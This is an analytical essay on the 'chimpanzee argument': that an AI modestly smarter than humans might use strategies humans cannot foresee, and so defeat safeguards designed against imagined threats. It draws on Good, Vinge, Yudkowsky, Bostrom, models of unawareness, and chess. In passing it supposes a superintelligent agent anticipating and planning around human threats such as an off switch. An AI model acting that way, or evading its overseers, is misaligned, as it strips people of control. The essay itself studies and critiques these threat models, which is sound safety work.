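# Whether small cognitive gaps can produce strategies that weaker minds cannot foresee

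## The argument from humans and chimpanzees

The chimpanzee argument starts from a comparison of humans and chimpanzees, whose minds differ little by some measures. Humans build reactors, issue bonds and vaccinate their children, while chimpanzees do none of these things and, as far as anyone can tell, cannot conceive of doing them. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this contrast to suggest that an agent only modestly smarter than humans could take kinds of action that humans cannot foresee. If they are right, this is a problem for anyone designing safeguards, since most safeguards are designed against threats that somebody has already imagined.

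Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. By some measure, human and chimpanzee minds differ little.
2. Humans have whole classes of strategy that chimpanzees cannot conceive.
3. The cognitive difference explains the new classes.
4. A comparably small step above humans could do the same.

Therefore a modestly smarter agent may act in ways of a kind humans cannot foresee.

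In premise 2, a class of strategy is a set of plans that share some idea, so anyone who lacks the idea cannot conceive of any of the plans. A chimpanzee can run when it sees a man coming with a net, but it cannot anticipate a parliament's vote to sell its forest, because it has no concept of votes, sales or land ownership and would not acquire one however long it watched the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives a simpler example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he says that chimpanzees cannot represent the number thirty-seven at all. Foresight can also fail in milder ways, such as when an observer knows all the options but guesses the wrong one. How alarming the conclusion is depends on which kind of failure it refers to.

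Premise 3 is the causal one, and it is easy to overlook. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not, but humans are also far more numerous, and they talk and write. Yudkowsky treats this as a problem of dividing credit, in which any share of the achievement assigned to large populations, writing, or bigger brains with better algorithms cannot also be assigned to the others. He then gives the obvious retort that without human brains there would have been no writing to credit. A chimpanzee that could receive skills directly from other chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra. So the causes work jointly, and premise 3 requires the cognitive difference to be an active cause rather than only a precondition.

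The word "small" must mean the same thing from premise 1 to premise 4. If it means few changes to the design of the brain, then premise 4 describes an agent whose design improves on the human one by a few changes. Such an agent might outscore every human on every test, so calling it "modestly smarter" would introduce a second measure without saying so.

### A difference in degree or in kind

Premises 1 and 2 are in tension, and people debated that tension long before computers existed. In its entry on uniquely human cognition, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces one side back to Plato and Aristotle, who held that only humans reason abstractly and deliberate about morals. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, in the fourth century BCE, doubted that the boundaries between species were so firm. Charles Darwin gave the doubt its modern form in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he found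 "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of humans and those of the higher animals and concluded that the gap, though great, was one of degree and not of kind.

Two species differ in degree when both have an ability, such as self-control, but one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has an ability that the other lacks altogether. A possible example, according to the encyclopedia, is understanding that someone else holds a false belief. Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree still has opponents. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that only humans grasp relations between relations.

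The chimpanzee argument combines Darwin's view that the underlying mental difference between humans and chimpanzees is one of degree with his opponents' view that the resulting difference is one of kind. This is coherent because, as the encyclopedia points out, gradual growth in one mental trait can produce a difference in kind in another. But it is a substantive claim about how minds work, and either part can be challenged. Someone who thinks the underlying difference is itself one of kind has no reason to grant premise 1, and premise 4 then loses its support, because the human case no longer shows a small step having a remarkable effect. Someone who sees only differences of degree in both cause and effect will doubt that premise 2 describes anything as sharp as a new class.

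### Who has made the argument

The argument's best-known proponents assert different parts of it and have cognitive gaps of very different sizes in mind. None of them states it in exactly the four steps above.

The argument began with the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The passage doesn't mention chimpanzees, and it assumes an enormous gap in intelligence from the start.

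The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the comparison with animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted a change as radical as the one that separates humans from "the lower animals", and remarked that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also drew on experience to make the point about foresight. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which they could not know what would happen.

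Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in some way that speed alone could not provide. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no, which lends some support to premise 3 because it suggests that a mind's make-up sets limits that extra thinking time does not remove. The example gives less support to premise 4, because Vinge thought the step to strong superhumanity would be profound, and it is much easier to believe that a profound step would have unforeseeable results than that a small one would.

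Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives the fullest defence of the claim that the step from chimpanzees to humans was small. In a 2013 paper on how much ability a mind gains from each further improvement to itself, he writes that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He argues that size probably explains little of the difference in ability, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if enlargement were enough. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in better algorithms. Evolution produced these by blind mutation and selection, he adds, and the fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last.

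From there Yudkowsky argues for something close to premise 4. He says there is no known reason why improving a mind should become sharply harder just past the human level, and that humans lack some useful abilities, such as rewriting their own source code. He grants that our ancestors may have crossed thresholds that can be crossed only once, but he finds it very hard to believe that no big ones remain. This is a reasonable case that minds can improve beyond the human level. Whether the next small improvement would open new classes of strategy is a separate question, and the paper is mainly about the speed of self-improvement, not the limits of foresight.

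When the paper does discuss foresight, its example both supports and weakens the argument. People in the eleventh century did not imagine much of what the twenty-first can do, let alone conclude that it was possible. But Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the two centuries to time, with at most a small contribution from genetic change. If so, people with brains as good as ours can fail to foresee whole classes of strategy, and the step that premise 3 attributes to cognition can sometimes happen without a difference in cognition.

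The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most compact statement of this argument in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). He showed pictures of Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, and Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. He said their brains are basically the same, except that one is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. Those tricks cannot be very complicated, he argued, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only 250,000 generations have passed since the last common ancestor. He concluded that some "relatively minor changes" led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that any further change to "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences.

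Bostrom's version is the only one of these that derives premise 1 from evolutionary time. The derivation is a good argument that the human line can have acquired only limited new inborn machinery, but it doesn't limit what a brain can learn after birth, and Witten had several centuries of other people's mathematics to learn from. The corollary is also about consequences in general, rather than foresight in particular. Bostrom discusses foresight later in the talk, when he asks why chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this even better.

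The popular website Intelligence Explosion describes human evolution as an outside observer might have seen it. Early members of the human genus look much like other animals with brains, and humans share 99% of their coding DNA with chimpanzees, so the observer might have expected the new brain to bring a gain in speed of about 50%. The example is meant to show that a small measured difference is a poor guide to its effects, but the difference it cites is in DNA, which is not a sensible measure of minds.

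In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that humans losing control of superhuman AI is "the default outcome" of building it. A page in the book's online supplement, *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, argues from the historical record. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that, to the naked eye, it looks as if "some kind of dam broke". Nobody has found evidence that *Homo erectus* tried to build nuclear reactors and did it badly. This is a strong way to put premise 2 because it needs no theory of intelligence. For the same reason it leaves premise 3 open, and they say they do not know what kind of dam it was.

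### The common ancestor

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither, which biologists usually place between about six and eight million years ago. Bostrom's figure of 250,000 generations fits this range, since at 25 years each they come to 6.25 million years. Short versions of the argument often wrongly say that chimpanzees turned into humans. The pseudonymous blogger bternarytau (2018), for instance, writes that going from chimp brains to human brains took only about five million years and required only minor changes of structure. Bonobos like Kanzi split from chimpanzees well after the human line had separated, so the two species are equally close relatives of ours.

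The correction affects the argument from time but not the comparison between living species. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lines split, and we cannot test the cognitive abilities of their common ancestor. If the ancestor's mind was weaker than a modern chimpanzee's, the human line gained more ability in those six million years than the comparison of Kanzi and Witten suggests. If it was stronger, the human line gained less.

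The rest of bternarytau's reasoning holds despite the mistake, and it is a neat argument that intelligence can exceed the human level. A lineage whose intelligence is rising will start a technological civilisation about as soon as it is able to. Humans therefore have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start one, and it would be a strange coincidence if the process improving their brains had reached its limit just then.

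### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

Another argument often accompanies the chimpanzee argument and makes it seem stronger than it is. It concerns Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (according to *Deep Blue* on Arbital, a former reference site with a large section on AI safety). If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must be unable to predict all of its moves, including the engineers who wrote it, at least when they have no machine to help them.

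An observer who cannot predict a stronger mind's moves can still know a good deal about the outcome. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observes that as we grow more confident of a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. Suppose an onlooker gives each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a 5% chance, and a second machine picks among the same twenty at random. The onlooker assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet should bet on Deep Blue to beat a strong amateur and on the second machine to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something good, whereas a surprising move from the second machine is probably a blunder.

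The point holds for any stronger player, with a few limits that Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes. It does not hold in a simple enough game. A human who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can draw against a perfect player, because both can play perfectly. A program that surprises people is also not necessarily more competent than they are, since it may be less competent but search in places where they seldom look.

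The Deep Blue point does not establish the chimpanzee argument's conclusion that a stronger mind's strategies will be of a kind the weaker mind cannot foresee. Kasparov could have listed every legal move open to Deep Blue, but he could not tell which one it would play. The chimpanzee in the forest is much worse off, because no list it could draw up would include the vote in parliament. By the logic of prediction, anyone who faces a stronger player in a sufficiently rich game will always be in Kasparov's position. The four premises are needed to show that they will also be in the chimpanzee's.

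### The main replies

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Against premise 1, *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, published in Philosophy Now, follows the biologist John Maynard Smith in ranking language with sexual reproduction and multicellular life among evolution's few major transitions, which would make the human step very large. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes cultural accounts of human cognition that challenge premise 3. In these accounts, modest mental differences made culture possible, and culture then produced the differences in kind.

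Critics have objected most to premise 4. Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* argues that humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, a change no later mind can repeat. Other critics deny that intelligence lies on a single scale, which would leave "a step above humans" without a clear meaning. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, rejects the conclusion. He argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and that humans, who can think abstractly, can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

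## What it means for a strategy to be unforeseeable

The chimpanzee argument concludes that a smarter agent could act in ways of a kind humans cannot foresee, and "cannot foresee" covers failures of very different depth. A chess player who expected another move has failed to foresee something, and so has a chimpanzee whose forest is about to change hands. What the observer would need in order to do better gives a way to grade these failures:

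- An *unpredicted* strategy was among the options the observer knew, but the observer did not expect it.
- An *unconceived* strategy is one the observer would not have thought of, but would recognise as good when shown it.
- An *unrecognisable* strategy is one the observer would not judge likely to work even with the full plan in hand, until somebody supplied further facts.
- An *incomprehensible* strategy is one the observer could not understand even after seeing it work and hearing it explained.

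Each grade describes a strategy relative to a particular observer at a particular time, so the same machine can be routine to one observer and incomprehensible to another.

### Four cases

Foresight hardly fails in noughts and crosses. An observer may guess wrongly whether a perfect player will open in the corner or the centre, but a competent observer still gets a draw.

A strong chess move is also unpredicted, since the observer can list every legal move. The plan behind the move is harder to classify. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that chess players know in principle all the moves but not all their consequences. A player might dismiss a queen sacrifice on her list as a blunder until somebody shows her the ten moves that follow. By the definitions above, the sacrifice is unrecognisable to her. But with enough time she could have worked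 out its consequences alone, because they follow from rules she already knew.

A tenth-century householder who wanted a cooler home might move somewhere colder or run stream water over nearby surfaces. If she had not thought of using the stream, it would be an unconceived strategy, and she would see the point as soon as a neighbour suggested it. She would not see the point of a plan for an air conditioner, however long she thought about the rules she knew. She does not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so she has no reason to expect the machine to cool anything. If she drew the plan herself by accident, she would throw it away. Arbital calls agents that can win with such plans "strongly cognitively uncontainable", meaning that they know facts we don't and can use them in strategies we would not recognise in advance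 as successful. The air conditioner is unrecognisable to the householder but not incomprehensible, because she could learn the missing facts.

A chimpanzee in the same room might learn that cold air comes out of the vent, and perhaps which button starts the machine, but nobody knows how to teach it the relation between pressure and temperature. The machine is incomprehensible to the chimpanzee, which has no language in which to receive an explanation and presumably also lacks the concepts the explanation would use. Humans have language, so a smarter agent that wanted to explain itself to humans would have a far better audience than a human has in a chimpanzee.

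Nobody can give a human reader an example of a strategy that humans cannot understand, because a reader who understood the example would disprove it. The claim that humans cannot understand some things, which philosophers call cognitive closure, therefore needs support other than examples.

### Missing knowledge and missing ability

The air conditioner is the most vivid of the four cases, but it involves no cognitive gap. Both parties are *Homo sapiens*, as in Yudkowsky's comparison of the eleventh century with the twenty-first, and a tenth-century baby raised today could train as a refrigeration engineer.

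In premise 2, "cannot" has to mean that chimpanzees could not conceive certain human strategies even if they were taught. The householder has merely not been taught, so her case does not support premise 2, though it shows how much an intelligent person can miss for lack of knowledge.

It does support a weaker version of the conclusion. An opponent need not be smarter than humans to use a strategy they can't recognise, as long as it knows something relevant that they don't. This version requires none of the four premises, while the claim about incomprehensible strategies requires all of them. For a person designing safeguards in advance, the weaker version is nearly as bad, because an opponent has no reason to supply the missing facts. The difference appears afterwards, when the victims of an unrecognisable strategy, if they survive, can study what happened and prepare for the next attempt.

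The weaker version also leaves open where the agent would get its extra knowledge. The householder would not have learned how refrigerants behave just by thinking. Somebody had to run experiments. An agent that must do the same needs time and equipment, and people may notice what it is doing.

### Rich domains

The room for surprise depends on the domain. Writers on AI safety call a domain *rich*, relative to a given mind, when its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that mind to find all the best strategies, and its known rules provide no easy way to prove that a given outcome cannot happen.

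Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, meets only the one about size. The game is too large to search completely, but anyone can prove that a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however good the player is. A chess match between two people in a hall is rich, because a player could also bribe the referee, drug the opponent's water or switch two pieces while she is looking away. Arbital makes the same point about noughts and crosses, where perfect play doesn't protect you from an opponent who pays a bystander to punch you. Every game and every computer is part of the physical world, so a proof about the rules doesn't cover what can happen outside them.

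In a rich domain, each agent examines only a tiny part of the possibilities, so a less able agent can surprise a more able one by looking elsewhere. Human engineers mostly consider circuits they can understand, so they keep components separate and try to suppress stray effects. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best, so it isn't limited in these ways. One such program, run to produce a circuit with a steady oscillation, produced one that worked as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. The engineers had not thought of that solution, but they understood it once they had traced it. The program could not have explained the circuit or done the rest of an engineer's job.

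Two agents can surprise each other in this way, but the chimpanzee argument depends on a one-way relation, in which humans can conceive of nearly everything chimpanzees can and much more.

### Why ordinary models leave no room for unawareness

Economists and logicians have tried to define exactly what it means not to have thought of something, partly because people sign contracts that don't cover events they never imagined. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes lack of information, where a person doesn't know which of several possibilities is true, from lack of conception, where a person hasn't thought of one of the possibilities. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. The possibility of such a disease had never occurred to her, so she didn't wonder whether her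 patient had it.

The usual model of knowledge has no place for this doctor. It starts from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which it is raining. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues ask three things of unawareness:

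1. If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
2. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular: K(U(E)) = ∅.
3. If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Most models add that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so that K(Ω) = Ω. Together these assumptions rule out unawareness in one line:

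U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the doctor is unaware of AIDS. By condition 3 she is unaware of her unawareness, so by condition 1 she does not know that she does not know about her unawareness. But by condition 2 she does not know about her unawareness in any state, and she knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know about it. The assumptions contradict each other unless U(E) is empty, which means that she is never unaware of anything.

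Dropping K(Ω) = Ω does not fix the model if the agent still knows whatever follows from what she knows, because Dekel and colleagues prove that such an agent knows nothing at all if she is unaware of even one thing. They attribute this to the model's use of the same states as both the modeller's descriptions of the world and the agent's. The doctor cannot reason about states that mention AIDS unless she has thought of AIDS.

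*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* disputes how general this result is. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends the ordinary model for two of them, according to its 2016 extended abstract. The dispute is about which notion the three conditions capture. The doctor's kind, in which a possibility is entirely absent from her thinking, is the one that matters for foresight.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, repaired the model by replacing the single set of states with many sets, ordered by how much their vocabularies can express. The true state may belong to a set with a rich vocabulary, while the states the agent considers possible belong to a set with a poorer one. An event can then be true, false, or inexpressible in the available vocabulary.

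Schipper's survey adds figures to their example of the sale of a firm. The firm is worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might cut the value by $20, but he has never thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows what the other has missed, and neither suspects that they have missed something too. At a price of $100, the owner is glad to sell shares he thinks are worth $100 or $80, and the buyer is glad to get shares she thinks are worth $100 or $120. In standard theory, differences in information alone would not lead rational people to trade, because each would take the other's eagerness as a warning. Here the owner can attribute the buyer's eagerness to her ignorance of the lawsuit.

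The repaired model describes what an agent has left out, but not whether the agent could learn the missing words. The householder and the chimpanzee therefore look alike in the model, which is fair because their positions are similar until someone tries to teach them.

### A game with a missing move

In the small game that Halpern and Rêgo use, player A can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass the turn to player B. B then has two possible moves, but A knows of only one, which would leave A with 0, so A stops. Had A known that B would choose the other move, A would have passed and done better.

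Different payoffs turn the missed opportunity into a trap:

| What happens | A gets | B gets | Does A know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A passes, B shares | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A passes, B seizes | −10 | 3 | No |

As far as A knows, passing leads to sharing, and 2 is better than 1, so A passes. B prefers 3 to 2 and seizes. A has made no reasoning error, and a much cleverer A with the same list of moves would lose the same way. Extra intelligence would help only if it led A to add the missing move.

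Halpern and Rêgo analyse such games by writing a separate version of the game for each view a player might hold. In their generalised equilibrium, each strategy is a best response within the version the player believes in, and they prove that every such game has at least one of these equilibria. Schipper doubts that equilibrium is the right tool here. The usual justification for it is that players learn each other's strategies through repeated play, but players can't have learned to expect a move they had never imagined.

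### Changing one's mind after a discovery

Once A has seen B seize, A has to form beliefs about a larger game. Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for learning, can rule possibilities out but can't add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding them, and distinguishes discovering new consequences from discovering new acts. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans. The nuclear chain reaction was a new act because it gave people another way to produce electricity and explosions, which they had long known about.

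In their framework a state specifies what every known act would lead to. Suppose the householder knows two acts, opening the shutters and running the stream, and two consequences, a cool house and a hot one. That makes four states. When she learns of the air conditioner there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to whether the machine works. Karni and Vierø show that, if her choices before and after the discovery are consistent in certain ways, the relative probabilities of the old states carry over:

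π(s) / π(s′) = π′(E(s)) / π′(E(s′))

Here π and π′ are her probabilities before and after, s and s′ are two old states, and E(s) is the pair of new states that s has split into. If she thought "only the stream will work" was twice as likely as "only the shutters will work", she should still think so.

The rule gives her no probability that the air conditioner will work. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's first probabilities come from either. That is fair, but the missing probability is the one that matters most to someone worried about new strategies. The rule is also doubtful when the discovery is evidence about the old options. A householder who learns why the air conditioner works may also learn something about evaporation, which should make her more confident in the stream.

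### Unconceived theories in science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that we are probably still in the householder's position, even though physics is now well developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his observation that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when their evidence supported equally well a radically different theory that nobody had yet conceived. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present theories in this way. Stanford's historical cases aim to show that earlier scientists had failed to think of the later ideas, rather than considering and rejecting them. He infers that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too. If they do, some strategies may depend on causes that nobody has yet described.

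Philip Kitcher and others answer that a bare possibility is no reason to give up a good theory, and that the sceptic should produce a rival theory. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but it is little help against an opponent who may already have the rival and be keeping it secret. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* restates an objection to the historical step, denying that history gives evidence of such rivals in particular domains of science. Defenders of current theories would still have to show that there are probably none.

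Chakravartty (2007) gives the most useful reply here, in *What you don't know can't hurt you*. He grants that scientists fail to conceive of alternatives and adds that anyone surprised by this "has clearly not been paying attention". But he argues that some parts of a theory are less at risk than others. Physicists in the twentieth century held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge because they could manipulate charged things in highly systematic ways. Detailed causal knowledge of that sort is likely to survive a change of theory. If he is right, future physics will contain surprises, but engineers will still be able to do most of what they can do now.

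Stanford's history, like the air conditioner, gives only limited support to the chimpanzee argument, because humans eventually conceived all the theories on his list with much the same brains as the people who had missed them. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that there may be countless hypotheses which, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive". He attributed this to a lack of experience, which people can later gain.

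### What an observer can still foresee

Outcomes are often easier to foresee than the moves that lead to them, as with Deep Blue. Observers usually base such forecasts on the stronger agent's goal, but *Vingean uncertainty* describes how much they could infer without knowing it. A person who found a huge alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical power without knowing what the power was for. Many goals require energy, so an observer can expect a capable agent to seek it before learning the agent's goal. Karni and Vierø's distinction between acts and consequences also helps here. A bank cannot list every way of robbing it, but it knows that robbers want the money, so it can keep less money in the building.

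Physical limits hold whether or not anybody has thought of the strategy. No chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. Thermodynamics limits even air conditioners that nobody has designed yet, and a cleverer designer can approach the limit but not exceed it. For a machine that takes heat from a room at 22°C and releases it into outdoor air at 35°C, the limit is about 23 units of heat moved for each unit of work. This comes from the formula T_cold / (T_hot − T_cold), with temperatures in kelvin, which gives 295/13.

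These limits are only as reliable as the physics behind them, and Chakravartty's argument is a reason to trust the parts of it that engineers use every day. But limits of this kind are also loose. The laws of thermodynamics allowed for air conditioners in the tenth century, long before anyone invented one.

An observer can also foresee being surprised. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that a person can know they are unaware of something, though they cannot know which particular event it is. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and who assign a value to them in advance. Halpern and Rêgo add a "virtual move" to the player's own version of the game to represent whatever the opponent might do that the player has not thought of. They suggest that a country may sue for peace if it suspects its enemy has a weapon, even if it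 has no idea what the weapon is.

Player A could have used a virtual move. Suppose A assigns probability p to B having and using an unknown move, and guesses that A would then lose 10. Passing is better than stopping only if 2(1 − p) − 10p is greater than 1, so p must be below 1/12, or about 8%. If A can ensure that no move of B's, known or unknown, would make A lose more than 2, passing is better for any p below 1/4. A still has no idea what B might do, and the guess at p may be poor, but capping the loss triples the risk A can accept.

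## How to tell whether a cognitive gap is small

Premise 1 of the chimpanzee argument is that human and chimpanzee minds differ little by some measure. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that works across species, so writers use quantities such as brain volume or years of evolution instead. These measures give different sizes for the gap, and none has a well-understood connection to what a mind can do.

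### Measures of the gap between the species

| Measure | Chimpanzees | Humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 275–500 cm³ | 1,050–1,500 cm³ | about 3 to 4 times |
| Brain size, allowing for body size | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 times |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 6–8 billion | about 16 billion | 2 to 3 times |
| Energy used, apart from food | none | over 2,000 watts per person | no finite ratio |

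The volumes come from Scott Alexander's essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, and the human volumes are from a sample of 46 men. Even with agreed figures, it is unclear whether a threefold gap is small. The second row of the table gives the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is usual for its body size. Mice score 0.5. Alexander points out that the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human if you divide the scores (5 times against 3 times), but smaller if you subtract them (2 units against 5).

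Brain volume is also a weak guide to ability. Yudkowsky notes that human brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain twice the average size. A 25% larger brain cannot be enough for superintelligence, because people's brains already vary by that much.

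Better design may have caused some of the growth in brain volume. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had merely let a smaller brain do the same work, natural selection should have shrunk the brain. It grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that the better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks smaller when measured by genetic difference or by the time since their lines split. The genetic difference is usually given as about 1%, but that figure counts only single-letter changes in stretches of DNA that line up. Including inserted and deleted stretches makes it several times larger. Bostrom based his version of premise 1 on the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split, which is less than a tenth of the time since the human and mouse lines split.

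The last row of the table measures effects on the world. Vinding observes that humans once harvested energy only through digestion and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Six hundred quintillion joules a year is over 2,000 watts for each of eight billion people, or about twenty times what a person gets from food. But people ten thousand years ago had much the same brains and used little energy besides food and firewood, so this measure can rise enormously with little change in brains.

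A gap that is small when measured in neurons or DNA has had large effects when measured in watts, but this contrast depends a good deal on the choice of units. It becomes informative when a theory connects the two measurements. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. At *k* = 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes. Had *k* been about 0.6% higher, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand and raised *k* in careful steps. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has a comparable understanding of how ability depends on a mind's resources and algorithms.

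Premise 4 needs such an understanding because it refers to a "comparably small" step above humans. Measured in hardware, the comparable step is a three- or fourfold increase. But according to Vinding, chess programs needed about a million times more computing power, as well as better software, to get from novice to world champion. The step could also be measured in design improvements, but nobody has counted how many separate humans from chimpanzees.

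### The width of the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal only with other people. They imagine a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's line, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein are all near the left, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues towards planet-sized computers. He puts the two humans so close together because they have the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be far off to the right.

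Yudkowsky measures cognitive gaps by differences in brain design, whereas Hofstadter may have been thinking of what Einstein achieved. The choice of measure affects forecasts of AI progress. If the whole human range is narrow in design, a developer whose AI matches the dullest human might expect it to pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that forecast. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast building a car from scratch concludes from their similarity that his own will be as fast as the best of them soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But the slow cars are rocket cars with faults such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is done, while getting from the first two-mile-an-hour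 car to a rocket car might take two centuries. People may likewise be better and worse copies of one design.

Grace uses genetics to support the analogy. New harmful mutations arise in every generation as selection removes others, so people always carry some. If many of these affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to improve the brain's design.

A commenter asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of a design they already had. Grace answered that it would be strange to put great effort into AI and have only broken copies of a good design. This part of her case is less convincing now, because developers get much of their progress by training similar designs with more data and computing power.

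The rocket car analogy weakens one argument for premise 4. If Einstein was merely a copy of the same design with fewer faults, then the distance between him and an average person isn't evidence of what a small improvement in design would do. The analogy doesn't affect the comparison with chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee is a working copy of a different design.

Human performance varies widely. *The range of human intelligence*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts grants that practice and non-cognitive skills may explain some of this variation.

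Alexander considers an imaginary scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the dullest human 50, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. This scale would fit both the wide range of human intelligence and AI's slow progress through that range, though he finds it shocking that humans could be so far beyond other animals. The scale would also be a problem for the chimpanzee argument, because it would make premise 1 false.

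In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett offers a way to keep premise 1. He distinguishes competence, what someone can do now, from the ability to learn. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat him easily, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett thinks people differ much less in how fast they learn, and attributes much of the remaining difference to faults like those in the rocket cars.

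Learning ability is the more relevant measure for premise 2, which concerns strategies that chimpanzees could not conceive even with teaching. Humans probably differ little from one another in learning ability. But chimpanzees fall far below humans, since no amount of teaching enables them to learn algebra. Using this measure therefore supports premise 2 but weakens premise 1.

### Chess ratings and the ceiling of chess

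Chess allows a more exact comparison, because the Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is D points behind an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 700 points, 10^1.75 is about 56, so E is about 1/57, or 1.7%. In a hundred games the weaker player might get three or four draws and no wins.

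Vinding uses chess ratings to argue against Yudkowsky's picture. A novice is rated about 800, and Carlsen's record is 2882. Vinding says estimates suggest that perfect play would rate about 3600. If so, the best human is about 2,100 points above a novice but only about 700 below perfect play. Yudkowsky's picture would lead one to expect the larger gap to be between the best human and perfect play.

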